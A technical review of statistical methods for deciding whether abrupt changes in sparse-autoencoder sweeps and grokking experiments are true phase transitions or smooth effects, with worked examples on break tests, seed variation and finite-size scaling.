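The 0.7 similarity threshold is also a pass/fail cutoff, so it can exaggerate a gradual change. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* compares SAEs trained on less data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For a BatchTopK SAE trained on 5 million tokens, the encoder and decoder pairings agreed for 67% of latents, but only 2% also met the threshold. With 50 million tokens, the figures were 83% and 29%.

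Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, avoid the threshold by averaging similarity over all matched pairs. Their average was about 0.80 for TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M, and they argue that researchers should report such a score routinely. The rarest latents averaged 0.51 and the most frequent 0.96, so the overall score depends on how many rare latents a dictionary has.

Song and colleagues also found that TopK SAEs agree better across training runs than ReLU SAEs, while Paulo and Belrose found the opposite, as did Gerasimov and colleagues. One possible reason is that Song and colleagues tuned each design to maximise agreement. The measures of agreement also differ, and a ReLU dictionary with many rare latents scores worse when agreement is averaged over all pairs.

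High agreement between runs can also come from a shared starting point. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) re-examines a design whose dictionaries are unusually similar across runs. An ordinary TopK SAE was even more consistent when every run started from the same precomputed directions. On a vision model, its mismatch score was 0.07, compared with 0.24 for the re-examined design and 0.43 for TopK SAEs with random starts. Two other studies, one by Paulo and Belrose and one by Gerasimov and colleagues, varied the starting weights but kept the data order fixed, so fully independent runs might agree less than theirs did.

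### Jumps in agreement

Agreement between seeds can serve as an order parameter in a sweep, and it sometimes changes smoothly. As Gerasimov and colleagues raised k from 32 to 48, 64 and then 80, the share of stable latents fell from 62% to 56%, 52% and then 50%.

Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, found a drop in stability that looks more like a transition. They trained sparse autoencoders on a smaller Pythia model, with three seeds at each of k = 64, 128 and 256, and the share of stable latents was 64%, 56% and 3%. Latents that were dead or almost never active explain part of the drop, since only 21% of latents were active often enough to analyse at k = 256. Even among those, only about 16% were stable.

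With no runs between 128 and 256, we cannot tell how steep the change is. A latent counts as stable only if it has a match in both of the other runs, so one failed run out of three could pull the stable share close to zero even if the other two agreed well. Comparing each pair of runs separately would show whether this happened.

Gerasimov and colleagues report a similar jump as dictionary size grows. At layer 7 of Pythia-160M, the share of latents that almost never reappear was 6% with about 16,000 latents, 10% with 33,000 and 47% with 66,000. Over the same range, the share fell from 14% to 5% at layer 4 and rose only from 6% to 11% at layer 10. A general effect of dictionary size should have appeared at those layers too, so a problem specific to layer 7 or to the reference run is more likely. Repeating the comparison with a different reference run would test whether the reference run is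 the cause, without any new training.

Lower agreement between runs of a large dictionary doesn't necessarily mean its latents are worse. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 latents on artificial data with 80 features. The dictionaries had an average similarity of 0.95 to the true features but only 0.77 to each other. Because there are more latents than features, each run can represent the same features with a different set of latents.

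### One run per setting

For the four SAE variants described earlier, Chanin estimated how much of the variation in each score came from the variant, the training seed and fluctuations during training. The variant accounted for 78% of the variation in the share of latents that are alive, and the seed for almost none. On a test of how well a single latent identifies a concept, the variant accounted for 5% and the seed for 71%. One run per setting may therefore be enough to compare the share of live latents, but not scores on that test. These percentages are rough because they come from three seeds per variant, which Chanin calls the minimum. The nine metrics on which a different variant won with each seed are weaker evidence of noise, because picking winners at random would give three different ones 38% of the time.

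A single successful run proves that success is possible at that setting, but a single failure is compatible with a success rate as high as 95%. Using the same seed throughout a sweep over k or λ does not fix this. It can give every SAE the same starting weights, which may make neighbouring runs more alike than independent runs would be, and so make the curve misleadingly smooth.

If there is only enough compute for one run per setting, a fine grid with independent seeds is still useful. If the jump happens at a fixed threshold, the results should switch once and stay switched. If only the odds are changing, the results should go back and forth between two levels over a range of settings.

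Repeating the runs on either side of a jump is a more direct test. Suppose five runs on one side all fail and five on the other all succeed. If the true chances of success were 40% and 60%, this would happen only 0.6% of the time. If they were 20% and 80%, this would happen 11% of the time, and getting below 5% would take seven runs on each side.

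## A sweep with few points: testing a break against a smooth curve

Repeating the runs on either side of a jump shows whether the two settings differ, but not the shape of the whole curve. To find the shape, researchers fit curves with and without a break and compare them. Most sweeps have so few settings that this comparison is difficult.

Suppose a researcher trains TopK SAEs at eight values of k, each about 1.4 times the one before, and rates the average monosemanticity of the latents from 0 to 100. (These numbers are invented.)

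| k | 20 | 28 | 40 | 57 | 80 | 113 | 160 | 226 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 81 | 79 | 80 | 80 | 75 | 69 | 61 | 51 |

The score stays near 80 and then falls. Many readers would see a break somewhere around k = 70.

### Curves for the same eight points

A straight line models the score as falling by the same number of points at each step in k. When the scores are plotted against the logarithm of k, which spaces the settings evenly, the best-fitting line falls by 4 points per step. Its squared error (the sum of the squared distances between the scores and the line) is 158.

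Segmented regression with one break fits a line whose slope changes at a single point, called a kink. The best fit here is almost flat up to k = 68 and then falls by 8 points per step, with a squared error of 5.8. A line that jumps at the break but keeps its slope has the same number of parameters.

A third option has a break whose sharpness the data can choose. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed it for curves that show how a network's performance changes with scale. With one break, the formula is

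y = a + b x^(−c₀) [1 + (x/d)^(1/f)]^(−c₁f).

When x is far below d, the bracket is close to 1, and the distance between y and a follows a power law with exponent −c₀. When x is far above d, the exponent is −(c₀ + c₁). The constant f sets how gradually one power law changes into the other. The middle 80% of the change in exponent happens while x grows by a factor of 81^f, which is about 6 for f = 0.4 and 1.25 for f = 0.05. As f approaches zero, the bend becomes a corner, but a single break never becomes a jump. A steep drop between two level stretches requires two breaks close together, and therefore nine constants instead of six.

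Caballero and colleagues fitted this form and four simpler formulas to the smaller scales in a benchmark, then compared how well each predicted the larger ones. This form was the most accurate on 69% of the image tasks and 75% of the language tasks. But they note that, with enough breaks, it can fit any smooth curve, so a good fit is not evidence that a break exists.

In the invented sweep, it is nearly impossible to determine how sharp the bend is. A curve with an almost perfect corner near k = 83 has a squared error of about 2.8, while a curve with f = 0.4, whose bend spreads over a sixfold range of k, has an error of 3.4. Both curves start from a plateau near 80, and they differ by less than two points at every setting.

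### How much better a break has to fit

A curve with more parameters nearly always fits better, so the squared error alone can't settle the matter. A common correction is AICc, the version of Akaike's information criterion for small samples. For n points, a squared error S and K parameters, it is

AICc = n ln(S/n) + 2K + 2K(K + 1)/(n − K − 1),

and lower is better. K includes the size of the noise, so a line has three parameters (intercept, slope and noise) and a line with a break has five (these three, the place of the break and the change in slope).

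For n = 8, the terms that penalise parameters come to 12 for the line and 40 for the broken line. The broken line must make up the difference of 28 through 8 ln(S), so it has to cut the squared error by a factor of e^(28/8), or about 33. The requirement eases quickly as the number of settings grows:

| Settings | Cut needed by a broken line | Cut needed by a smoothly broken power law |
|---|---|---|
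| 8 | 33-fold | undefined |
| 10 | 4.5-fold | 400-fold |
| 12 | 2.5-fold | 16-fold |
| 20 | 1.4-fold | 2.2-fold |

The smoothly broken power law has seven parameters, counting the noise. A sweep of eight settings is too small to judge it at all, because the last term of AICc divides by zero.

In the invented sweep, fitting a break cuts the error 27-fold compared with a straight line but gives a slightly worse AICc (37.4 against 35.9). The straight line still clearly fits these scores poorly. A quadratic, which bends smoothly and has four parameters, has a squared error of 9.4 and an AICc of 22.6, far better than either.

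So the useful comparison is between a broken line and a quadratic. The quadratic scores better here, mainly because there are so few settings. The broken line's squared error is 1.6 times smaller than the quadratic's, but with eight settings it would have to be 10 times smaller for the broken line to score better. With 20 settings, 1.2 times smaller would be enough.

### Why more seeds do not replace more settings

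If the researcher trains five seeds at each setting and enters all 40 runs in the formula, a broken line needs to cut the squared error only 1.14-fold to be preferred, rather than 33-fold. But extra seeds add no data between k = 57 and k = 80, so the change there could still be a jump or a steep slope.

Runs at one setting can also share an error. The learning rate might suit k = 80 better than nearby values of k and raise the score of every seed there. If such errors have variance τ² and seeds have variance σ², the average of r seeds has variance τ² + σ²/r. With τ = 1 and σ = 2, this falls from 5 with one seed to 1.8 with five, but more seeds can never bring it below 1, because only runs at new settings can average out the shared error.

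Running several seeds is still worthwhile because it measures the noise directly. Suppose it gives an error variance of 2 for each plotted score (a typical error of 1.4 points). The researcher then doesn't have to estimate the noise from the fit and can use a simpler criterion: the squared error divided by 2, plus twice the number of constants in the curve. This comes to 83 for the straight line, 10.7 for the quadratic and 10.9 for the broken line. These values rule out the straight line, but the other two are too close to distinguish a smooth bend from a break.

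A researcher who can do 24 runs could therefore use 16 settings and add a second seed at every other one. That gives a rough measure of the noise and halves most of the gaps between settings. If runs split into good and bad clusters, each setting needs far more seeds.

### Searching for the break

The traditional test for a break is an F-test, which compares the drop in squared error with the error that remains. It would give p = 0.0013 if the researcher had decided beforehand to fit separate lines to the first four and last four settings, but the researcher chose that split because it fitted best.

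The problem in testing for a break is that its location is undefined if the curve has none. *The Greedy Bump Bias* (2026) explains that the statistician Robert Davies explicitly stated this problem for the location of a signal that may be absent. Searching for a break involves making many comparisons and keeping the most impressive, so the cutoff must be higher than in an ordinary test, which assumes one fixed comparison.

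Quandt proposed in 1960 to use the largest test statistic over all possible break points (Casini and Perron, 2018, *Structural Breaks in Time Series*). Andrews worked out the general theory in 1993. The resulting test, called sup-F or sup-Wald depending on the statistic, usually excludes break points in the first and last 15% of the data, because they would leave too few points on one side.

Andrews (2003), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, gives corrected cutoffs. For a change in one coefficient at the 5% level, the cutoff is 3.79 if the break is fixed at the middle of the data and 8.68 if the search covers the middle 70%. With that search, the estimated change has to be almost three standard errors instead of two. The same table implies that even searching only the middle 5% of a long series would double the false alarm rate from 5% to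 about 10% if the researcher kept the fixed-break cutoff.

These cutoffs assume long series. Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*, tested for a break in five decades of quarterly data on the US economy, about 200 observations. The standard cutoffs gave p = 0.008, but a simulation based on the same data gave p = 0.106, which is not significant. If that series is too short for the standard cutoffs, a sweep with eight points is certainly too short as well.

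Davies's remedy is an upper bound on the p-value. The researcher calculates the test statistic at each possible break point, plots the values as a curve, and considers how often that curve would rise through the highest level observed if there were no real break. The R package *segmented* includes this test, and Muggeo, in *davies.test {segmented}*, describes it as slightly conservative because it gives an upper bound. According to an older manual page on RDocumentation, the version for linear models works even for small samples.

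A cruder bound for the invented sweep multiplies 0.0013 by the number of gaps where the break could be. If each side needs at least two settings, there are five such gaps, so the bound is about 0.007. The straight line still fails, but the seeds already showed that, and the result doesn't favour a break over a bend.

A sweep may have several breaks. Bai and Perron's method tests no break against one or more, then one against two, and continues until a test finds no further break. Boldea and Hall (2025), in *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics*, suggest a 1% significance level for each step if the researcher allows up to five breaks, which keeps the whole sequence within 5%. Eight settings are too few for this method because a straight piece needs at least three points before its fit can have any error, which leaves room for only two pieces.

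Locating a break is harder than detecting one. For the US data, Hansen's best estimate was the end of 1980. One method gave a 90% interval of three years around that date, and another gave a 30-year interval that did not include it. When Hansen plotted the squared error against the possible dates, the plot had no clear minimum, as expected when a break is weak or absent. The same plot for the variance of growth had a sharp V at the end of 1983. Such a plot is easy to make for an SAE sweep.

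### Simulating a smooth curve

Boldea and Hall recommend always getting the cutoff from simulation, even when a published table applies. Their procedure fits the model without a break, multiplies each leftover error by a random number (such as +1 or −1), and adds the result back to the fitted curve. This produces an artificial data set with similar noise and no break. The researcher searches it for a break in the same way as the real data, and repeats the process 400 or 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of artificial data sets with a result at least as strong as the real one.

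Eight settings give only 256 patterns of signs, and reversing every sign gives the same test result. The p-value therefore can't be smaller than 1/128, or 0.8%. Drawing the noise from the measured variation between seeds avoids this limit.

For SAEs, the more important change is to simulate from a smooth curve instead of a straight line. The researcher could fit the quadratic to the invented scores, generate 1,000 artificial sweeps from it, and fit both the quadratic and the best broken line to each. If the broken line often fits better by a factor of 1.6 or more, a smooth curve could easily have produced the original result.

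The answer depends on which smooth curve the researcher picks, and a curve that bends sharply enough will match any break. This suggests repeating the simulation with smoothly broken power laws of different sharpness. If the test rejects every curve with f above 0.1, for example, then the exponent changed mostly within a factor of about 1.6 in k. That sets an upper limit on the width of the change but does not show that the width is zero.

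### Correcting for many metrics

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods for finding breaks in training runs. These include tracking the slope of the loss curve, scores for single abilities, or losses on individual examples, and fitting models that divide a whole set of metrics into phases. An SAE sweep can have dozens of metrics to test. If researchers test 20 independent metrics and none has a real break, the chance of at least one result below p = 0.05 is 64%.

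The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. If the invented score was the most striking of 20 metrics, its p-value rises from 0.007 to 0.13, which is no longer significant evidence against even a straight line. This correction is too strict when metrics overlap, as many SAE metrics do. A simulation can account for the overlap if it keeps all the metrics from one run together. The researcher records the strongest break in any metric in each artificial sweep, then compares the strongest break in the real sweep with those values.

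Physicists searching for new particles call this problem the look-elsewhere effect. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (2026) points out that the size of the correction depends on what counts as "elsewhere", which is partly a matter of judgement. In an SAE sweep, it could cover every metric, layer and choice of axis the researcher examined, including in unpublished plots. Repeated checks count too, because a researcher who keeps adding runs until a break appears has had many chances to find one.

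The cleanest solution is a second sweep. The researcher uses the first sweep to choose a metric and the location of a suspected break, then trains with new seeds and tests only that metric at that location. An ordinary test is then valid because the new data weren't used to make the choice.

### Comparing whole distributions

Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024), in *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, compare everything a model writes at neighbouring values of a control parameter, so they don't have to choose an order parameter. For each point halfway between two neighbouring values, they pool the outputs from the L values to the left and the L values to the right, and measure how different the two pools are. Peaks in this difference mark possible transitions.

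Their preferred measure is

D = ½ Σ (p(x) − q(x))² / (p(x) + q(x)),

where p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities of output x in the two pools. It is 0 if the pools are identical and 1 if they have no outputs in common, and it reflects how well an ideal classifier could tell which pool an output came from.

In one experiment, the prompt asked whether a number was larger than 42, and the number was the control parameter. D had a clear peak at 42 for a Mistral model trained to follow instructions, but was flat for models without such training. When the prompt was just a number, the Pythia models had a peak between 2020 and 2021. Arnold and colleagues attribute this peak to how the models split text into tokens, since numbers below 2021 take one token and those from 2021 take two. The change in output is real, but it isn't evidence of what the models know about those years.

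A peak shows where the output changes fastest, so a smooth curve can produce one too. Arnold and colleagues varied the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, and found a peak near 0.5 for a small Pythia model. They consider it closer to a crossover than a phase transition, partly because a similar peak appeared for a trivial model that picks words by their overall frequency. In another test, D peaked at three points in training where the output changed at a single saved checkpoint and then changed back. Pooling six checkpoints on each side averaged out these outliers.

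A finer grid can help distinguish a jump from a slope. If the change is smooth and L = 1, D shrinks with the square of the spacing. For example, if the probability of some output falls from 0.60 to 0.50 between two settings, D is 0.010. If a setting added in the middle has a probability of 0.55, D is about 0.0026 for each half. If the probability jumps instead, D stays at 0.010 for one of the halves.

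Arnold and colleagues note that a trained classifier can stand in for exact probabilities when only samples are available. They did not apply the method to SAEs, but in an SAE sweep the samples could be latents, each described by properties such as how strongly it activates and how similar it is to its nearest neighbour. The classifier would predict whether a latent came from the settings on the left or on the right.

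In a TopK SAE, the average latent is active on a fraction k/M of inputs, so a classifier given activation frequencies can partly infer k. It would then find a difference at every midpoint, which could hide a peak. Dictionaries trained at the same setting with different seeds also differ, so the classifier must be tested on held-out runs, and the difference between settings has to exceed the difference between seeds. Eight settings leave only three usable midpoints with L = 3 and seven with L = 1.

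### Cusps that coincide

One way to answer doubts about a single metric is to show that several change at once, as Hong and Hong (2025) do in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*. They trained a transformer with 3.6 million parameters to predict Shakespeare one character at a time, using five seeds. The loss fell smoothly, but several statistics of the generated text changed sharply around epochs 230 to 250. For example, the average length of correctly spelled words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 letters. The changes appeared with all five seeds, so they are unlikely to be due to a lucky run.

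Hong and Hong's main order parameter is the dispersion of correct words. They divide the text into windows of 21 words, count the correct words in each, and divide the variance of the counts by their mean. The dispersion equals 1 for a Poisson distribution, which describes rare, independent events. During training, the dispersion of correct words went from near 1 to well below it, while that of incorrect words moved the other way. Each distribution's KL divergence from a Poisson distribution changed at the same time. Hong and Hong conclude that a metric artifact could not make so many independent measures change together.

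These measures are related, however, because every word in a window is either correct or incorrect, so each count determines the other. If each word is correct with probability p, independently of the rest, the dispersion is 1 − p for correct words and p for incorrect ones. As p rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the dispersion for correct words falls from 0.9 to 0.1, while the dispersion for incorrect words rises from 0.1 to 0.9. The KL divergence for correct words also depends only on p and rises from roughly 0.003 to 0.7. A gradual improvement in spelling would therefore produce all of these changes without a phase transition.

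A steady rise in p cannot explain why the dispersion of correct words briefly returned to about 1 around epoch 240. The paper also reports that the number of different misspelled words peaked near epoch 250, and interprets this as the model getting worse before it reorganises. But the number of different errors can rise while the total number of errors falls, because a model that starts to write longer words has more ways to misspell them.

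The sampling method may also have sharpened the changes. Hong and Hong generated text greedily, so the model always wrote its most probable character. A character whose probability rises from 49% to 51% can then go from never appearing in a given context to always appearing. This threshold affects even continuous statistics of the text. Sampling characters from the same saved models in proportion to their probabilities would test whether greedy sampling sharpened the changes.

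Hong and Hong identified the cusps from plots and did not fit a smooth curve as an alternative. They also trained only one size of model. Comparing sizes could distinguish a transition from a simple threshold effect, but they leave that to future work.

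## Grokking: testing for a transition across system sizes

A phase transition should get sharper as the system grows, so the most direct test is to repeat a sweep at several sizes. Three studies in 2026 applied this idea to grokking, in which a neural network memorises its training examples and only much later learns to handle new ones.

The usual task is addition modulo a prime number p, which works like addition on a clock with p hours. If p is 97, for example, 60 + 50 = 13. There are p² pairs of numbers, and the researcher trains the network on a fraction f of them. The network soon gets all the training pairs right but does badly on the rest. After much more training, its accuracy on the remaining pairs rises quickly to almost 100%.

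Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, attribute the delay to a competition between a solution that memorises the answers and a general one that works for every pair. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) identifies the general solution as a calculation with Fourier waves. Training usually includes weight decay, which penalises large weights and so favours the solution that gives equally confident answers with smaller ones. Memorising requires larger weights with each extra example, while the general solution stays the same. Above some critical amount of data, the general solution needs smaller weights than memorising does, and the network eventually switches to it. When Varma and colleagues took a network that had grokked and trained it further on a much smaller dataset, it went back to memorising.

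### Choosing a size and an order parameter

Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, used p as the system size and f as the control parameter. They used the same small transformer for every p, with two layers and a width of 128. They argue that changing the width or depth would change the class of model, while increasing p gives the same model a larger version of the same task.

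For an order parameter, they looked inside the trained network. They ran it on up to 7,600 pairs that it had not seen in training, recorded the activation vectors just before the output layer, and found the directions in which those vectors vary most. The order parameter is

m = ln(variance along the five leading directions / variance along all the others).

A network that has memorised its training data spreads its variance over many directions, while one that has grokked concentrates it in a few. The measure m is 0 when the top five directions hold half the variance and 2.9 when they hold 95%. Because m has no threshold or upper limit, it avoids some of the artifacts that affect accuracy.

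The first sweep covered 13 primes from 53 to 251 and 10 training fractions from 0.15 to 0.80, with 50 seeds at each combination. That makes 6,500 runs for addition alone. A second sweep used six primes from 149 to 397 and 11 fractions between 0.36 and 0.46, again with 50 seeds.

### Curves that cross

In the first check, m rose more steeply with f when p was larger. If the slope had stayed the same, the change would have looked like a crossover. But sharpening alone is weak evidence of a phase transition, because a larger p also comes with more training pairs. Random differences between runs may then matter less, which can also steepen the average curve.

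The second check uses the Binder cumulant, which physicists calculate from repeated measurements of the order parameter:

U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩ / (3⟨m²⟩²)

The angle brackets denote averages, here over the 50 seeds at one setting. In a magnet above its critical temperature, m follows a bell curve around zero, so U is 0. Well below that temperature, m is close to one of two opposite values, so U is 2/3. U gets closer to these limits in larger magnets, so the curves of U against temperature for different sizes cross near the critical temperature.

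The crossing follows from a formula called finite-size scaling. Near a continuous transition at f_c, the order parameter depends on size as

m = p^(−a) F((f − f_c) p^b),

where F is the same function for every size. The factor p^(−a) cancels in U, because the top and bottom of the fraction both contain four powers of m. At f = f_c, the argument of F is zero whatever p is, so U has the same value at every size.

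Some drift in the crossings is normal even at a real transition. *1/9 Magnetization Plateau in a Classical Kagome Ising Ferromagnet* (2026) explains that the formula needs corrections in small systems, but the crossings should converge as the size increases. In *Information-Driven Phase Transition on Weighted Graphs with Spontaneous Dimensional Sensitivity* (2026), the crossings fail this check by spreading apart, which the paper interprets as an effect that exists only in small systems.

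In the first grokking sweep, the crossings clustered around f = 0.39, with a spread of 0.057. In the second, they clustered around 0.418, with a spread of 0.019. Neither sweep showed a significant drift with p. The nearest fractions on the first grid were 0.35, 0.40 and 0.50, so 0.39 is an interpolation, and the difference between the two estimates is unsurprising. The first sweep also covered subtraction and multiplication, which crossed at about 0.465 and 0.431.

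The cumulant behaves differently here than in a magnet, because m is positive on both sides of the threshold. For a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ,

U = (2/3) / (1 + σ²/μ²)².

U is therefore close to 2/3 where the runs all memorised or all grokked, and it dips where they disagree. Two curves with a dip can cross more than once. Bi and colleagues kept only the main group of crossings. Their original summary of the addition sweep gave 0.411 instead of 0.39.

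U also depends on where the zero of m is set, so adding the same constant to every m changes σ/μ and can move the crossings, even though the networks are the same. Subtracting the average m at each setting before taking powers would remove this dependence. All 50 seeds at a setting also share one random choice of training pairs, so they share any error it causes.

### Growing fluctuations

The third check is about the susceptibility, which measures how strongly the order parameter fluctuates. As in the simulations of the early universe, its peak should keep growing with size at a transition (here as a power law) and level off at a crossover. Bi and colleagues defined it as the variance of m between seeds, times the number of seeds, and fitted two curves to the height of the peak:

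A pᶜ (transition) and A(1 − e^(−bp)) (crossover).

The power law's AIC was better than the crossover curve's by 11.4 in the first sweep and 16.8 in the second. Both curves have two parameters, so the difference in AIC depends only on their squared errors. With one peak per prime, the crossover curve's squared error was about 2.4 times as large as the power law's in the first sweep and 16 times as large in the second.

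This comparison is weaker evidence against a crossover than it appears, because the crossover curve rises fastest at the start and so can never grow faster than in proportion to p. If the real peak grew faster than that, the power law would fit much better, even if the peak levelled off at p = 1,000. An S-shaped curve that levels off beyond the tested range would be a fairer alternative, although data from six primes could hardly exclude it. Bi and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only a simple alternative.

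Another problem is that the grokking study calculates susceptibility by multiplying the variance of m across runs by the number of seeds, which is always 50. For a magnet, physicists multiply the variance of the average magnetisation by the number of atoms. Even at a transition, that variance shrinks or levels off as the magnet grows, so the susceptibility grows only because the number of atoms does. With the multiplier fixed at 50, the peak can grow only if the runs differ more in m at larger p. This could happen because grokked networks concentrate their variance more strongly when p is larger, which would stretch the scale of m. Dividing m at each p by the gap between its memorised and grokked values would correct for this.

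The range of sizes is also narrow, since the largest prime is only 7.5 times the smallest. Bi and colleagues' estimates of the exponent b in the scaling formula ranged from 0.5 to 3.0 depending on which pair of sizes they used, so they make no claim about exponents.

### A threshold or a deadline

Every run stopped after at most 40,000 training steps, and this limit could create a boundary even if there is no transition. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, trained 384 configurations of a different network on modular arithmetic and found that the time to generalise was roughly inversely proportional to the square of the amount of data. At some training fraction, the typical time to generalise will equal the step limit. Most runs below that fraction will still be memorising when training stops, even if all of them would grok eventually.

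The dependence on weight decay fits this explanation. Varma and colleagues predict that the critical amount of data does not depend on weight decay, provided training continues long enough. But when Bi and colleagues varied both settings at p = 113, the boundary in f moved with weight decay. A deadline would cause such a shift, because stronger weight decay speeds up grokking. In *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (Verma, 2026), the typical grokking time fell from 1,090 to 83 epochs as weight decay rose from 0.1 to 2.0. A simple test would be to double the step limit and see whether the crossing moves to a smaller f. If it did, at least part of the boundary would be due to the deadline.

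With a fixed number of steps, larger systems also get less training per example. Each step used 512 pairs, so at f = 0.40 each training pair came up about 18,000 times when p was 53, but only about 325 times when p was 397.

The fixed width has a similar effect. Nine of the 13 primes in the first sweep are smaller than the width of 128, so the network has room to give each number its own dimension. All six primes in the second sweep are larger, so the network is small relative to the task. According to *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024), wider networks need less data to grok, so keeping the width fixed probably raises the threshold at large p.

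Theory suggests that the threshold fraction should fall as p grows. *Why Do You Grok?* (Mohamadi, Li and colleagues, 2024) proved that a network in the early phase of training, when its internal features barely change, cannot generalise unless it is trained on at least a constant share of all pairs. Later in training, a share that shrinks roughly as p^(−1/3) is enough for a two-layer network with suitably small weights, and the paper's experiments supported this rate. At that rate, the share about halves between p = 53 and p = 397.

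The crossing near 0.4 does not contradict the theorem, which covers a different network and gives a sufficient, not necessary, amount of data. But if the threshold fraction would fall toward zero with enough width and training time, the control parameter should be f multiplied by p^(1/3) instead of f, and the common crossing would depend on the fixed width and step limit.

### Jump or kink

If grokking is a phase transition, it could be either first-order, with a jump, or continuous. Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, derived a first-order transition for a simplified model. Three signs can help distinguish first-order from continuous transitions in experiments.

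Near a first-order transition, both states can occur at the same setting, so the order parameter's distribution has two peaks and the Binder cumulant has a deep minimum. *Subsystem Symmetries and Fracton Models in Quantum Error Correction* (2026) contrasts this with a continuous transition, where there is one peak and no such minimum. In the first sweep by Bi and colleagues, the minimum extrapolated to 0.00 ± 0.16 for very large p, which slightly favours a continuous transition. In the second sweep, it extrapolated to −0.67 ± 0.11 because the cumulant became negative at the two largest primes. But the distribution of m across seeds had only one peak at those sizes, so they left the type of transition unresolved.

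One outlying run can make the cumulant negative, even without two states. If 49 runs have m = 1 and one has m = 5, U is −1.05. The search for two peaks could also have missed a small second group. Bi and colleagues looked for two peaks in a smoothed distribution of m, and for a wide gap with groups of balanced size on either side. A cluster of five runs out of 50 would not have met the balance requirement, and smoothing can hide a small peak.

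Partial generalisation is some evidence against a jump. Using close to the critical amount of data, Varma and colleagues trained a network whose test accuracy rose late, as in grokking, but only to 83%. They explain this as a mixture of the two solutions. If every trained network used only one solution, final accuracy should be either low or high.

The third sign is hysteresis, which means that the outcome at a given setting depends on where the system started. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (Ersoy and Wiesner, 2026) demonstrated it in a three-layer network without nonlinearities, trained on data with two features to learn. Starting from random weights, the network learned both features within about 10 epochs. It was also started from weights trained under a stronger penalty, at which it learns only one feature. Back at the original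 penalty, it kept just that feature for about 5,500 epochs and then suddenly learned the other. Starting from weights that encoded neither feature, it took over 10,000 epochs to learn both.

The network can get stuck because the loss has a separate valley for each number of learned features, and random noise in training has to push the network over the barrier between valleys. If this is right, the logarithm of the waiting time should rise linearly with batch size divided by learning rate. Results from five learning rates, with 50 seeds each, fitted that line closely (R² = 0.991). The experiment shows that hysteresis can delay learning, but it doesn't show that hysteresis causes ordinary grokking, because the network has only 170 parameters and Ersoy and Wiesner chose the starting points to trap it.

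A hysteresis test for modular addition would train two networks at each f, one starting from a grokked network and the other from a network that has memorised. At a first-order transition, the two should end in different states over a range of f around the threshold. They could also differ because training is too short, so the researcher should extend the runs and check whether the range keeps shrinking.

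### Other choices of size and control parameter

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks*, also used p as the system size but used training time as the control parameter. They trained a two-layer network on half of all pairs, with 350 runs across seven values of p, and recorded when each run first reached 50% test accuracy. The spread in this time, relative to its average, shrank as p^(−0.71).

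They then shifted the average accuracy curves to a common midpoint and stretched the time axis by p^0.69. The seven curves nearly overlapped, which physicists call a data collapse. This is a stricter test than sharpening, because a single exponent has to align all the curves. The exponent also came from a separate calculation, based on how strongly pairs of neurons interact at p = 97.

Averaging over seeds might explain part of the result. Each seed used a different random set of training pairs, and the number of pairs grows as p², so differences between the datasets should shrink as p increases. The runs would then grok at more similar times, and the average curve would get steeper even if each run changed as gradually as before. Aligning every run at its own midpoint before averaging would show whether the change within a run also gets faster as p increases.

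In *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, Wang (2026) measured system size by parameter count, using eight networks with 81 to 2,001 parameters and six seeds each. The task was XOR, where the answer is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The networks learn abruptly, but Wang trained and evaluated them on the same four examples, which are the only ones XOR has, so there are no unseen examples to test generalisation.

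The study passes large gradients along a graph that links the parameters, which sets off cascades of updates. The largest cascade grows with the number of parameters N as N^D, and D rose from 0.90 before the networks learned the task to 1.20 afterwards. Each estimate of D combines all eight network sizes, so there is only one curve of D over time, which can't show whether the rise gets sharper in larger networks. The networks also learned at different times, between epochs 12 and 134, so estimates from that period mix networks that had learned the task with networks that hadn't. *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (2026), which applies a similar analysis to addition with p = 59, warns about this kind of mixing.

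Of the three studies, the one by Bi and colleagues is the most useful template for SAE sweeps, because it varies a setting and compares networks at the end of training. Verma did something similar with weight decay and found a boundary at about 0.016, but considered the grid too sparse for a full finite-size test.

### Choosing a size for a sparse autoencoder

Increasing only the dictionary size, M, which seems the natural measure of system size, changes the problem as well as its scale. The studied network's features stay the same, so the number of latents per feature rises. A small dictionary has to omit or combine features, while a large one has more latents than it needs. If a change in a sparsity sweep looks sharper at M = 65,000 than at M = 16,000, the reason could be the higher ratio of latents to features rather than the larger size.

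The amount of training per latent also changes with dictionary size, as the amount of training per pair did in the grokking study. With 500 million tokens and 50 active latents per token, the average latent is active about 1.5 million times in a dictionary of 16,000 latents and about 380,000 times in one of 65,000.

A better approach is to increase everything together and keep the ratios fixed, as the theory of sparse recovery does. This is possible with artificial data, where the researcher sets the number of features. One possible design is:

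| | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimension of the activation vectors | 64 | 128 | 256 |
| Features in the data | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
| Latents in the dictionary | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
| Features present in each input | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Range of k in the sweep | 2 to 8 | 4 to 16 | 8 to 32 |

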